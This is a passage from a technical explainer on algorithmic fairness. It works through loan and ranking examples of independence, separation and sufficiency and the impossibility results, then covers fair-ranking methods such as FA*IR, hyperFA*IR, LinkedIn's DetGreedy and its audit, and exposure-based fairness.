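# Fairness criteria beyond classification: ranking, recommendation, bandits, clustering and dimensionality reduction

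## What fairness in classification assumes, and what changes in other tasks

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science and statistics that studies whether automated decisions treat individuals and groups justly. Psychometricians have argued since the 1960s over what makes an educational test fair to different groups, but the present literature took shape in the 2010s, as banks, employers and courts came to rely on statistical predictions about people. Most of its formal definitions concern classifiers, which take a description of a person and return a yes or a no, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant.

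Many systems do something other than classification. A search engine ranks pages, and a music service recommends songs. Some programs try out options and learn which works best, while others group people into clusters or compress long records into a few numbers. Researchers have tried to apply the fairness definitions from classification to all of these tasks, but different parts of them fail in different tasks. Writing out the original definitions with numbers helps show which parts fail.

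### Four criteria and one table of loans

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) sets out the main fairness definitions for a bank that decides on loans. $D=1$ means the bank grants the loan and $D=0$ means it refuses. $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay and $Y=0$ means they would default. $G$ is the applicant's group. In an invented example, a bank has 100 blue and 100 green applicants, and 50 of the blue and 35 of the green would repay. The groups' base rates, the shares who would repay, are 50% and 35%.

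| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Granted, would repay | 40 | 20 |
| Granted, would default | 10 | 5 |
| Refused, would repay | 10 | 15 |
| Refused, would default | 40 | 60 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

**Independence**, also called demographic parity, requires equal rates of approval:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=\text{blue}) = P(D=1 \mid G=\text{green})$$

The bank lends to 50% of blue applicants and 25% of green ones, so independence fails.

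It is less obvious whether the bank is at fault. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out that a bank could satisfy independence by choosing carefully among blue applicants and carelessly among green ones, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. They also object that independence rules out the perfect predictor. A bank that knew who would repay would lend to 50 blue and 35 green applicants, which violates independence. Zhao and Gordon proved a general lower bound on the error that independence forces, which Dai and Xiao (2025) restate in *Embracing Contradiction*: the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates. Here that gap is 15 points. To lend to 50 people in each group, even the all-knowing bank must approve 15 green applicants who will default. If it lent to fewer blue applicants instead,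 it would turn away some who would repay.

The best argument for independence is that $Y$ may be measured inaccurately. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrant communities whose members lend to each other informally. Bank records miss those repaid loans and so understate how reliable the borrowers are. Someone who thinks the gap between 50% and 35% comes mostly from bad records has little reason to let decisions reflect it.

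**Separation**, also called equalized odds, takes the recorded outcome at face value and compares people who share it:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=\text{blue}) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=\text{green}) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1$$

The bank approves 40 of the 50 blue applicants who would repay (80%) and 20 of the 35 green ones (57%). Of the applicants who would default, it approves 10 of 50 blue (20%) and 5 of 65 green (8%). The bank violates separation because both rates differ between the groups. It also violates equal opportunity, a weaker version defined by Hardt and colleagues that compares only the applicants who would repay. A perfect predictor always satisfies separation, but not always independence.

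**Sufficiency** turns the comparison around. It starts from the decision and requires that the decision carry the same information about the outcome in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid D=d, G=\text{blue}) = P(Y=1 \mid D=d, G=\text{green}) \quad \text{for } d = 0, 1$$

Loans are repaid by 40 of the 50 blue applicants who receive them and 20 of the 25 green applicants, which is 80% in each group. Of the applicants refused, 10 of 50 blue and 15 of 75 green would have repaid, which is 20% in each group. Sufficiency therefore holds exactly. If the bank uses a numerical score $S$, then $S$ replaces $D$ in the definition. Calibration within groups is the special case in which a score of 0.8, for example, means an 80% chance of repayment in every group.

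So the bank can cite one number in its defense, a refused green applicant can cite another against it, and both numbers are correct. Mitchell and colleagues associate separation with the point of view of the person being judged, who knows that they would have repaid, and sufficiency with that of the lender, who knows only the prediction when deciding.

**Individual fairness** does without groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment. Let $d(x,x')$ be a distance between two people, and let $M(x)$ be the probability distribution over outcomes that the rule gives to person $x$. The rule is fair if, for every pair,

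$$\text{dist}\big(M(x), M(x')\big) \le d(x,x')$$

For a loan, with the usual statistical distance between distributions, this means that two applicants' chances of approval may differ by no more than the distance between the applicants. If they are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other's must be between 60% and 80%. A hard cutoff violates this limit if any two applicants less than 1 apart are on opposite sides of it, so in practice the rule has to involve some randomness.

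The table of loans cannot test individual fairness because it doesn't show which people are similar, a well-known difficulty with the definition. Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator or civil rights organisation supplying the distance, and they concede that justifying it is among the hardest parts of their framework. Any faults in the distance carry over to the rule.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

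The bank in the example could try harder and satisfy separation as well as sufficiency. It would not succeed, and the reason is arithmetic.

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. ProPublica was measuring separation, and Northpointe part of sufficiency.

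Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, with one equation. Let $p$ be a group's base rate. Let PPV be the precision, meaning the share of positive decisions that turn out correct. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of true negatives who get a positive decision, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of true positives who get a negative one. Then

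$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

The equation follows from counting. True positives make up a fraction $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. By the definition of precision, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false positives for each true positive. Dividing the false positives' share of the group by $1-p$, the share that is actually negative, gives the false positive rate.

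For the blue applicants the equation gives $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, the 20% found above. Suppose the bank wants the same precision and the same false negative rate for green applicants. Their factor $p/(1-p)$ is 35/65, so their false positive rate has to be about 11%. No model can change this, because $p$ does not depend on the model. Alternatively, the bank can equalise both error rates by lending to 28 of the 35 green applicants who would repay and 13 of the 65 who would not. Precision among green borrowers then drops to 28 of 41, or 68%.

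Chouldechova's data cover 6,150 defendants scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. The rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, which widens the gap further.

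Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding theorem for scores. Its three conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people whose actual outcome is positive, and equal average scores across groups for people whose actual outcome is negative. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

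In *Beyond Incompatibility*, Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022) state the conditions using group averages, which makes the proof very short. Let $u$ be the average score of actual negatives and $v$ that of actual positives, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate $p$, so $p = (1-p)u + pv$, or $p(1+u-v) = u$. Groups with different base rates can both satisfy this only if $1+u-v=0$. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, this means $u=0$ and $v=1$, which is perfect prediction.

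*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short proof that any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates are unequal. In that case, a score that satisfies independence and separation carries no information about the outcome, and no score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency. The paper also proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness.

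These theorems should probably worry practitioners less than their reputation suggests, because they concern exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) found on five real datasets that many models nearly satisfy all the conflicting measures if a small margin of error is allowed. If the invented bank lent to 26 of the green applicants who would repay and 9 of those who would not, its precision and both error rates would each come within about six percentage points of the blue figures. Whether that gap is tolerable is a matter of policy. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that the margin cannot shrink to zero unless the data approach one of their two special cases.

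Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, reconcile calibration and equal error rates in another way, by applying calibration to the score and equal error rates to the decision. In the version of the bank with equal error rates, blue applicants could receive a score of 80% if approved and 20% if refused, and green applicants 68% or 12%. These scores are calibrated, and a single cutoff at 50% reproduces the decisions, so the error rates still match. However, approved green applicants are still less likely to repay than approved blue ones. When they applied the method to COMPAS, it removed the gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated, but it needs data informative enough to predict well in both groups.

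*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops a different assumption, that people behave the same way under any classification rule. If people respond to the rule, base rates are no longer fixed, and a classifier can have both equal error rates and equal precision across groups.

### What the definitions take for granted

Every calculation so far relied on four assumptions that a table of loans makes easy to miss.

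Fairness in classification assumes that the bank makes each decision separately, and that lending to one person doesn't take anything from another or change anything about them. This is only roughly true even in lending. Mitchell and colleagues note that refusing a loan to one family member can affect another's ability to repay.

Fairness in classification assumes that a true outcome exists to compare with the decision. In the bank example, the column of people who were refused but would have repaid is invented, because a real bank never finds out whether they would have. Decisions can also change the outcome. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (Blandin and Kash, 2021) describes defendants who will reoffend only if a judge sends them to prison. A system that sends them to prison because it predicts they will reoffend makes its own prediction come true, and it can meet equal opportunity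 by changing who counts as qualified.

Only one party has a claim to fairness. Everyone in the lending literature worries about the applicants and nobody about the bank.

Finally, the bank fixes its rule before using it. An auditor can then judge all the decisions as one batch, without having to consider what the bank learned while making them.

### Five other tasks

In **ranking**, the system takes a request, such as a search query, and a set of candidate items, each with an estimated relevance (how likely the user is to want it, or how much it is worth to them). It orders the items to be as useful as possible to the user, with more weight on the top positions because people read from the top and stop early. A common measure, discounted cumulative gain, multiplies the relevance of the item in each position $i$ by $1/\log_2(i+1)$ and adds up the results. The first three positions get weights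 of 1, about 0.63 and 0.5.

**Recommendation** uses a record of what users have clicked, bought or rated, usually without a query, to produce a short list of items for each user, often in order. The system optimises predicted engagement or satisfaction. The items come from suppliers such as musicians, shops and employers with vacancies.

A **bandit** algorithm, named after the slot machine or one-armed bandit, starts with almost no data. It has a set of options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. In every round it chooses an arm and sees the reward of that arm only. It has to balance trying arms it knows little about against using the one that looks best. The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost by comparison with always playing the best arm. If $\mu^*$ is the best arm's average reward and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm chosen in round $t$, regret after $T$ rounds is

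$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}$$

Suppose two arms give a reward 60% and 50% of the time, and in 1,000 rounds the algorithm plays the worse one 200 times. Its regret is $200 \times 0.1 = 20$. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

**Clustering** takes a set of points and a distance between them, and returns groups of nearby points. In the most studied versions the algorithm chooses at most $k$ centres and assigns every point to one of them. Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Clustering*, give the three standard objectives. Writing $d(j,\phi(j))$ for the distance from point $j$ to its assigned centre, the algorithm minimises one of these:

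- k-center: the largest distance, $\max_j d(j,\phi(j))$
- k-median: the sum of distances, $\sum_j d(j,\phi(j))$
- k-means: the sum of squared distances, $\sum_j d(j,\phi(j))^2$

The choice of clustering objective raises a question of fairness even before groups are considered. Suppose five households live on a straight road at kilometres 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, and the town can build one clinic anywhere along it. Under k-center, the clinic goes at kilometre 7, so nobody travels more than 7 km. Under k-median, it goes at kilometre 2, and the households travel 16 km in total, 12 of them by the remote household. Under k-means, it goes at the average position, kilometre 4. Dickerson and colleagues connect k-center with the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst off, and k-median with utilitarianism.

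Finding the exact optimum of these objectives is NP-hard and generally infeasible for large inputs, so researchers prove approximation factors for their algorithms. An algorithm with factor 2 never returns a solution whose objective value is more than twice the optimum. One classic method for k-center, which has factor 2, picks any point as the first centre and then repeatedly adds the point farthest from the centres chosen so far. On the road, with one clinic, it might pick kilometre 0, which leaves the remote household 14 km away, twice the optimal 7 km.

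The price of fairness is the ratio of the optimum with a fairness constraint to the optimum without one. If the town minimises total travel but keeps every household within 7 km of the clinic, the clinic has to stand at kilometre 7 and total travel rises from 16 km to 29 km. The price of fairness is then 29/16, or about 1.8. Unlike an approximation factor, which measures a shortcoming of the algorithm, the price of fairness would remain even with unlimited computing power.

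**Dimensionality reduction** turns a table with many numbers per person into one with few. The standard method, principal component analysis, keeps only each person's position along a small number of directions in the data. It picks the directions that minimise the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the original data and the data rebuilt from the compressed version.

### Where the assumptions fail

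| | Separate decisions | A true outcome | One affected party | Rule fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Fails | Partly: relevance varies with the searcher | Often fails | Fails if the ranker learns from clicks |
| Recommendation | Fails | Fails: relevance is a matter of taste | Fails | Fails |
| Bandits | Fails | Partly: seen only for the chosen arm | Varies | Fails by design |
| Clustering | Fails | Fails | Mostly holds | Holds |
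| Dimensionality reduction | Partly | Fails, though the original data give a reference | Mostly holds | Holds |

The assumption that fails in the most tasks is that each decision is separate from the others. In *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) give the example of a news page, where only one article can be at the top. Many systems also avoid showing two similar items in a row, so one author's top story can push another author's article on the same subject further down, however good that article is. Rankings have no obvious counterpart to an approval rate, because every item gets a place and some places are worth far more than others. Much of the literature therefore uses exposure, the attention an item can expect from its positions.

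In clustering, a person's outcome can also depend on who else is in the cluster. Blandin and Kash cite work that treats drawing electoral districts as clustering, where how well a district represents a voter depends on who else lives there. For the same reason, balance, a popular fairness measure for clusters, is based on the mix of groups in each cluster. People's outcomes are less closely linked in dimensionality reduction. Once the directions are fixed, the method compresses each person's data independently, but everyone shares the same few directions, and a large group has more influence on which ones the method selects.

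The lack of a true outcome causes a different problem, because separation and sufficiency are both defined in terms of $Y$. In recommendation, relevance can replace $Y$, but a song's relevance depends on the listener. Ekstrand and colleagues mention a programmer and a herpetologist who both search for "python" and should get different results, whereas a credit score should not depend on the loan officer. In clustering, there is often no substitute for $Y$. Two sensible algorithms can divide the same data quite differently, and no later event reveals which was right. Independence is the least affected of the three criteria because its definition does not include $Y$.

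When several parties are involved, someone has to decide whom the rule should be fair to. On a job site, both the applicants looking for vacancies and the employers posting them have a plausible claim to fairness. Their roles reverse when a recruiter searches the same site for candidates.

Fairness can be harder or easier to achieve when the decision rule is not fixed. A bandit algorithm must sometimes choose an arm because there is little data on it, and if the arms are people, this exploration means treating some of them better or worse than their merit would justify. But Ekstrand and colleagues observe that when rankings are repeated, an item with a poor position today can have a good one tomorrow, so a system can be fair on average over many requests even though no single ranking could be.

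Most researchers have responded by writing new definitions for each task. Blandin and Kash propose one set for all of them. They replace the decision $D$ with the person's welfare $W$ under the system, and independence becomes

$$P(W \ge \tau \mid G=\text{blue}) = P(W \ge \tau \mid G=\text{green})$$

where $\tau$ is the least welfare that counts as a good result. For equal opportunity they replace "would repay" with a condition that needs no label: some available decision would have been good both for this person and for the decision maker. The formulas then apply to a cluster or a sequence of choices as readily as to a loan, and they catch the self-fulfilling prediction about defendants.

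This is neat, but whoever uses it still has to choose $W$ and $\tau$, which is the hard part. Dickerson and colleagues list the lack of a clear account of utility among the neglected problems of fair clustering. In ranking, someone has to quantify how much worse second place is than first.

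## Group shares in the top positions of a ranking

Independence compares groups' approval rates. In a ranking, the closest equivalent to approval is a position that readers reach before they stop. The simplest way to apply independence to rankings is therefore to check each group's share of the top $k$ positions, called a prefix of the list. Because readers stop at different points, most versions check many prefixes.

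*Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives an example in which four men and four women apply to a university that interviews its top four applicants in order. By score, the top four are a man (14), a man (12), a woman (11) and a man (10). If the university replaces the last man with the next woman, who scored 8, women hold half of the four places, as they do in the applicant pool, and the interviewees' total score falls from 47 to 45. But both women are still ranked below both men. If the university also swaps second and third place, the order becomes man, woman, man, woman, and the share of women is as close to half as possible whether one counts the first one, two, three or four places.

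### Measuring the gap and capping it

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, combined the gaps at many prefixes into one number, the normalized discounted difference:

$$\text{rND} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=10,20,\dots}\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\,\big|p_k - p\big|$$

Here $p_k$ is the protected group's share of the top $k$ and $p$ is its share of the whole list. The logarithm gives gaps near the top more weight. Dividing by $Z$, the largest value the sum could take, puts rND on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Lutz and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the measure from 1, so 1 is best in that version. For example, if a list of 30 people is half women, with 2 women in the top 10 and 8 in the top 20, the gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, and the weighted sum is about 0.113. The worst possible order would give 0.208, so rND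 is 0.54.

The measure is good for comparing lists, but it doesn't show how to build one or how large a gap is too large. Because it is computed only at every tenth position, it also doesn't change when two women move from first and second place to ninth and tenth.

*Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017) studies how to build a ranking that limits how many items from each group appear near the top. Someone must first choose a cap $U_{k,\ell}$ on the number of items with each property $\ell$, such as being a man, in the top $k$ positions, for each $k$. The algorithm takes these caps as given and searches for the most useful ranking that satisfies them. With two groups, a cap on one guarantees the other a minimum number of places, so allowing at most six men in the top ten means including at least four women.

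### FA\*IR and the test at every prefix

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, derived the limits from a statistical test. They borrowed a model of a fair list from Yang and Stoyanovich. Imagine filling the list by flipping a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the target share. On heads, the next place goes to the best remaining member of the protected group. On tails, it goes to the best remaining candidate from outside the group. A real list passes if coin flips could plausibly have produced so few protected candidates. The chance of $x$ or fewer heads in $k$ flips is

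$$F(x;k,p)=\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}$$

and a prefix with $x$ protected candidates fails if this chance is at or below the significance level $\alpha$.

With a target of 0.5 and a significance level of 0.1, the top three positions need not contain a protected candidate, because three tails in a row have a 12.5% chance. The top four need at least one, because four tails in a row have a 6.25% chance. The minimum rises to two at position 7, where the chance of at most one head falls from 10.9% (7/64) to 6.25% (8/128), and to three at position 9, where the chance of at most two heads falls from 14.5% to 9.0%.

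| Prefix length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum protected candidates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of that many or fewer | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 31% | 19% | 11% | 23% | 14% | 25% | 17% |

Zehlike and colleagues tried the test on searches they had run on XING, a job site used mostly in German-speaking countries. The top ten for "economist" had one woman, in first place, and the top ten for "copywriter" had one woman, in seventh. The top ten for "market research analyst", where men were the protected group, had two men, in second and eighth. All three lists fail the test with a target of 0.5, and only the market research analyst list passes with a target of 0.4.

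These thresholds are a little too strict, because each list must pass ten tests and can fail any of them. When a fair coin generates the lists, 6.25% have no protected candidate in the top four. Another 3.1% pass that test but have only one in the top seven, and another 3.5% pass both but have only two in the top nine. Altogether, 12.9% of fair lists fail instead of the intended 10%, and the figure grows with the length of the list.

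FA\*IR computes the overall failure rate one block of positions at a time and searches for a lower significance level for each test that brings this rate back to 10%. For a list of 100 with a target of 0.5, that level is about 0.021. The tests are not independent, since a list short of women at position 50 is usually still short at 51. The textbook correction for 100 independent tests would give 0.001, which would let far too many skewed lists through.

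To build the list, the algorithm sorts each group by score. At each position, it checks the table of minimums, recomputed at the corrected level. If the table requires another protected candidate, it takes the highest-scoring one left; otherwise it takes the highest-scoring candidate left from either group. With the uncorrected table above, the economists' list would get a second woman at position 7 and a third at position 9. The university's original top four would not change, because one woman in four meets the minimum.

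Zehlike and colleagues ranked the 1,000 defendants least likely to reoffend out of about 18,000 in the COMPAS data. African Americans made up 51% of the pool but 25% of the top 1,000 by score. FA\*IR with a target of 50% raised this to 46%, and the list lost only 1.4% of its discounted cumulative gain. The share stayed below 50% because FA\*IR's test allows shortfalls that could be due to chance. Although the overall loss was small, the worst-affected person on the list dropped 319 places.

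### Why a finite pool needs a different test

A coin has no memory, but a pool of candidates runs out. If 3 of 10 applicants belong to the protected group and the first two places go to one applicant from each side, 2 of the remaining 8 are protected, so the chance for the third place is 25% and no longer 30%. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA\*IR*, replace the coin with a random shuffle of the actual pool. The number of protected candidates in the top $k$ then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

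$$P(Y_k = y) = \binom{n_p}{y}\binom{n-n_p}{k-y}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

for a pool of $n$ people of whom $n_p$ are protected. The two distributions nearly agree while the list is a small part of the pool and drift apart once it exceeds about a tenth.

Suppose 10 of 20 applicants are women and the university looks at its top ten. A list with three women would pass the coin test, since the chance of three or fewer heads in ten flips is 17%. In a random shuffle of these 20 people, the chance of three or fewer women in the top ten is only 9%, so the list fails the shuffle test and the minimum rises to four. The shuffle test is stricter because drawing from a fixed pool tends to keep each group's share of the top ten closer to its share of the pool.

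The formula for repeated testing becomes unmanageable here, so hyperFA\*IR uses simulation. It shuffles the pool many times, records each shuffled list's lowest probability at any prefix, and sets the threshold so that only 10% of the shuffles fall at or below it. A real list's fairness score is the share of shuffles that are at least as skewed.

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues applied both tests to students at an elite university, ranked by grades. In one cohort of 56, students from poorer families made up 58% but were scarce in most of the upper part of the list. The shuffle test gave 4.1%, below the 10% threshold, so both it and the coin test flagged the list. In another cohort, women did so well that all of them appeared in the first 70% of the list, which left only men at the bottom. The shuffle test gave 1.7% and flagged this list, but the coin test did not.

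When a quota differs from the protected group's share of the pool, hyperFA\*IR gives protected candidates extra weight in the draw. If they are 30% of the pool and the target is 50%, each counts 2.33 times as much as another candidate. Their expected share starts at 50% and falls towards 30% as the pool empties. Giving each place a fixed 50% chance of going to a protected candidate would use up the protected candidates early and leave none for the lower places.

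### LinkedIn's talent search and an outside audit

LinkedIn sells recruiters a tool that searches its members and ranks the matches. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company made these rankings representative by gender. For each search, the target $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of all candidates who meet the recruiter's criteria. For every $k$, the number of candidates from group $g$ in the top $k$ positions must be between $p_g k$ rounded down and $p_g k$ rounded up.

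This is much tighter than FA\*IR. If 40% of the matches are women, the top 25 must include exactly 10 women, while FA\*IR's uncorrected test would accept 7. LinkedIn's algorithm, DetGreedy, first checks for groups about to fall below their minimum and takes the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. If there are no such groups, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group still below its maximum.

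The company tested it for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the new lists. The proportion of searches that met the minimum at every prefix rose from 33% to 95%. LinkedIn also tracked skew, the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top $k$ to its target share, and averaged the skew of the worse-off gender over all searches. For the top 100, this average, called MinSkew, rose from −0.259 to −0.011, so the worse-off gender's share rose from about 77% of its target to 99%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn gave the new lists to everyone. Because this result concerns messages rather than hires, it is only limited evidence that recruiters lost nothing.

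Geyik and colleagues chose to re-rank after scoring mainly because this works with any scoring model. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) give a theoretical reason for re-ranking in *Scoring Is Not Enough*. They proved, for a different measure of group fairness, that no rule that scores items one at a time can reach every achievable trade-off between usefulness and fairness, because a list's fairness depends on which items appear together.

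The first independent check came six years later, in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* by Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025). They used the cheapest version of the recruiting tool, at $170 a month, without LinkedIn's knowledge. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 queries from New York, repeating many of them on five consecutive days, and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender from first names, and these labels matched hand labels for 95% of 5,700 profiles.

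In nearly every query for which the auditors could see the full list of matches, women were under-represented in the top 25. The gap had almost disappeared by position 75. For a stricter comparison with LinkedIn's own figure of −0.011, the auditors used 12 queries with almost no hidden profiles. MinSkew was significantly worse than LinkedIn's figure at positions 25, 50, 75 and 100, and women were always the worse-off group. Short prefixes can't match a target exactly, but the gap at the very top remained after the auditors subtracted the best attainable skew. Women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 and top 50 from one day to another.

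With two groups, DetGreedy always meets its minimums, so the early gap could not occur if LinkedIn were running the published algorithm on the same people and labels as the auditors. LinkedIn may have changed its method since 2019, or it may calculate its targets from members whom the auditors' account could not see. Mislabelled names seem a less likely explanation, because random errors would not disadvantage women almost every time.

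Behzad and colleagues take the shrinking gap further down the list as a sign that LinkedIn still re-ranks by gender in some form. That inference looks weak, because every group's share has to reach its overall share by the end of the list, whatever the algorithm does, and several of the lists had fewer than 200 people. LinkedIn could settle the matter, and Quiñonero Candela, Wu and colleagues wrote in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) that the company would explore audits by vetted outside experts.

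### Merit, single failures and missing labels

The most questionable thing about group shares is that they ignore the scores behind a ranking. The university list with only men at the bottom ranked students by their grades, and it failed the fairness test because women had better grades. If the grades are accurate, it's hard to see what the university did wrong. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues assume that position should not depend on group, and they leave scores to future work.

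Geyik and colleagues reply that LinkedIn bases its targets only on qualified candidates. If everyone who meets the search criteria counts as a true positive, equal shares amount to equal opportunity. But this treats everyone who passes the filters as equally good, when the purpose of ranking them is to distinguish better candidates from worse ones. Zehlike and colleagues, in the FA\*IR paper, reply that the scores themselves may be biased. For example, if airlines give Black pilots fewer chances to fly, a ranking by flight hours repeats the unfairness. This is a good argument if there are already grounds to distrust the scores, but the test itself can't provide those grounds. Later definitions include merit directly in the rule.

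Another objection is that a single bad prefix is enough to fail a list. Under the table above, a list with four men followed by six women fails at position 4, although 60% of its top ten are women. A list with women only in positions 4, 7 and 9 passes with 30%. Defenders of the rule reply that recruiters stop reading at different points, and one who stops at position 4 of the first list sees no women. This is reasonable if many readers do stop there. Instead of pass or fail, FA\*IR can also report the strictest significance level at which the list would still pass. Exposure measures also weight each position by the attention it gets.

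All of these methods require knowing which group each person belongs to, and this information is often unavailable. Behzad and colleagues report that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. When they tried to infer race from names, their results matched human annotators' labels 65.5% of the time with four categories and 72% with two, and the annotators sometimes disagreed with each other. Their main results focus on gender.

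When correct labels exist but are expensive, an auditor can estimate group shares from a sample. Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, label a small sample that favours top positions and weight each labelled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a one in four chance counts as four. The resulting estimates are unbiased, which is enough to audit a system but not to re-rank with DetGreedy or FA\*IR, because these need a label for each candidate they place.

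### Overlapping groups and continuous attributes

FA\*IR and hyperFA\*IR handle one protected group at a time. Geyik and colleagues suggest treating every combination of attributes as a separate group, so three genders and three age bands make nine groups. Their DetGreedy algorithm is guaranteed to meet the minimums for up to three groups, and another of their algorithms provably meets them for any number of groups. Small groups still get almost no protection. For example, a group with 2% of the candidates has a minimum of zero until position 50.

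Allowing groups to overlap makes the computation hard. Celis and colleagues prove this with a graph, a set of points in which lines join some pairs. Each point becomes an item, each line becomes a property that its two endpoints share, and the list may contain at most one item with each property. A valid list of $n$ items then exists only if the graph has $n$ points with no lines between them, and finding such points is NP-hard. Real applications have far fewer properties than this, but no method yet gives strong guarantees for many overlapping groups at every prefix.

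Age and income raise a different difficulty, because a cutoff between groups is arbitrary: with a boundary at 40, people of 39 and 41 count as different and people of 41 and 80 as the same. The 2022 survey knew of no ranking method that avoided such cutoffs. Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, propose one that compares pairs of people. Let $N_+$ be the number of pairs in which the older person ranks lower and $N_-$ the number in which the older person ranks higher. The fairness of a list of $n$ people is

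$$\phi = 1 - \frac{|N_+ - N_-|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

which is 1 when the two kinds of pair balance. Swapping two neighbours of different ages changes $N_+ - N_-$ by exactly 2. The algorithm keeps swapping neighbours whose order adds to the imbalance until $\phi$ reaches the required level. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this reverses the smallest possible number of pairs.

Suppose four people, from best score to worst, are 25, 32, 41 and 58 years old. The older person ranks lower in all six pairs, so the algorithm must make three swaps. These can produce either 32, 58, 25, 41 or 32, 41, 58, 25, and both orders count as optimal, even though the second puts the best-scoring person last. A second version of the algorithm gives a larger penalty to swaps between people with very different scores. Ferrara and colleagues have proved a bound for this version only in a special case, where the total penalty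 is at most about 1.21 times the minimum for long lists. Their experiments suggest a factor of 2 in general.

The measure also does not protect the top positions, as prefix rules were designed to do. Suppose a ranking of 100 people of different ages puts the younger 50 above the older 50 and sorts each half from oldest to youngest. The older person is lower in 2,500 pairs and higher in 2,450, so $\phi$ is 0.99, yet a recruiter who reads the first 50 names would see nobody from the older half. There is still no rule that works without cutoffs and also holds at every prefix.

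## Exposure as the good that a ranking distributes

A fairness rule based on each group's share of the top ten results treats first and tenth place as equal, although far more people see the first. Readers start at the top of a list and stop partway down, a habit known as position bias. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, cite evidence that the top results get most of the clicks, often regardless of how relevant they are. On sites like Airbnb or Uber, people's income depends on those clicks.

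Exposure puts a number on this. Let $v_j$ be the fraction of users who look at position $j$, and let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that the ranking policy puts item $i$ there. The item's exposure is

$$\text{Exposure}(i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j$$

A company can estimate $v_j$ by experiment, for instance by moving items up and down the ranking and measuring clicks. Most researchers instead use the weights from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), $1/\log_2(1+j)$.

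The share of exposure that goes to the top positions depends heavily on the choice of weights. In a list of six, the logarithmic weights give the top three positions 64% of all exposure. Biega and colleagues also use a steeper curve, which gives the top three 90%. In that curve, each position gets half the attention of the one above, and positions past the fifth get none.

### Six applicants and a linear program

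Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine a site that shows employers six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevances of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and the three women 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. A relevance of 0.82 means that 82% of the employers who run this search would find the applicant suitable. (The paper prints slightly lower relevances, in two versions, but its results fit these.)

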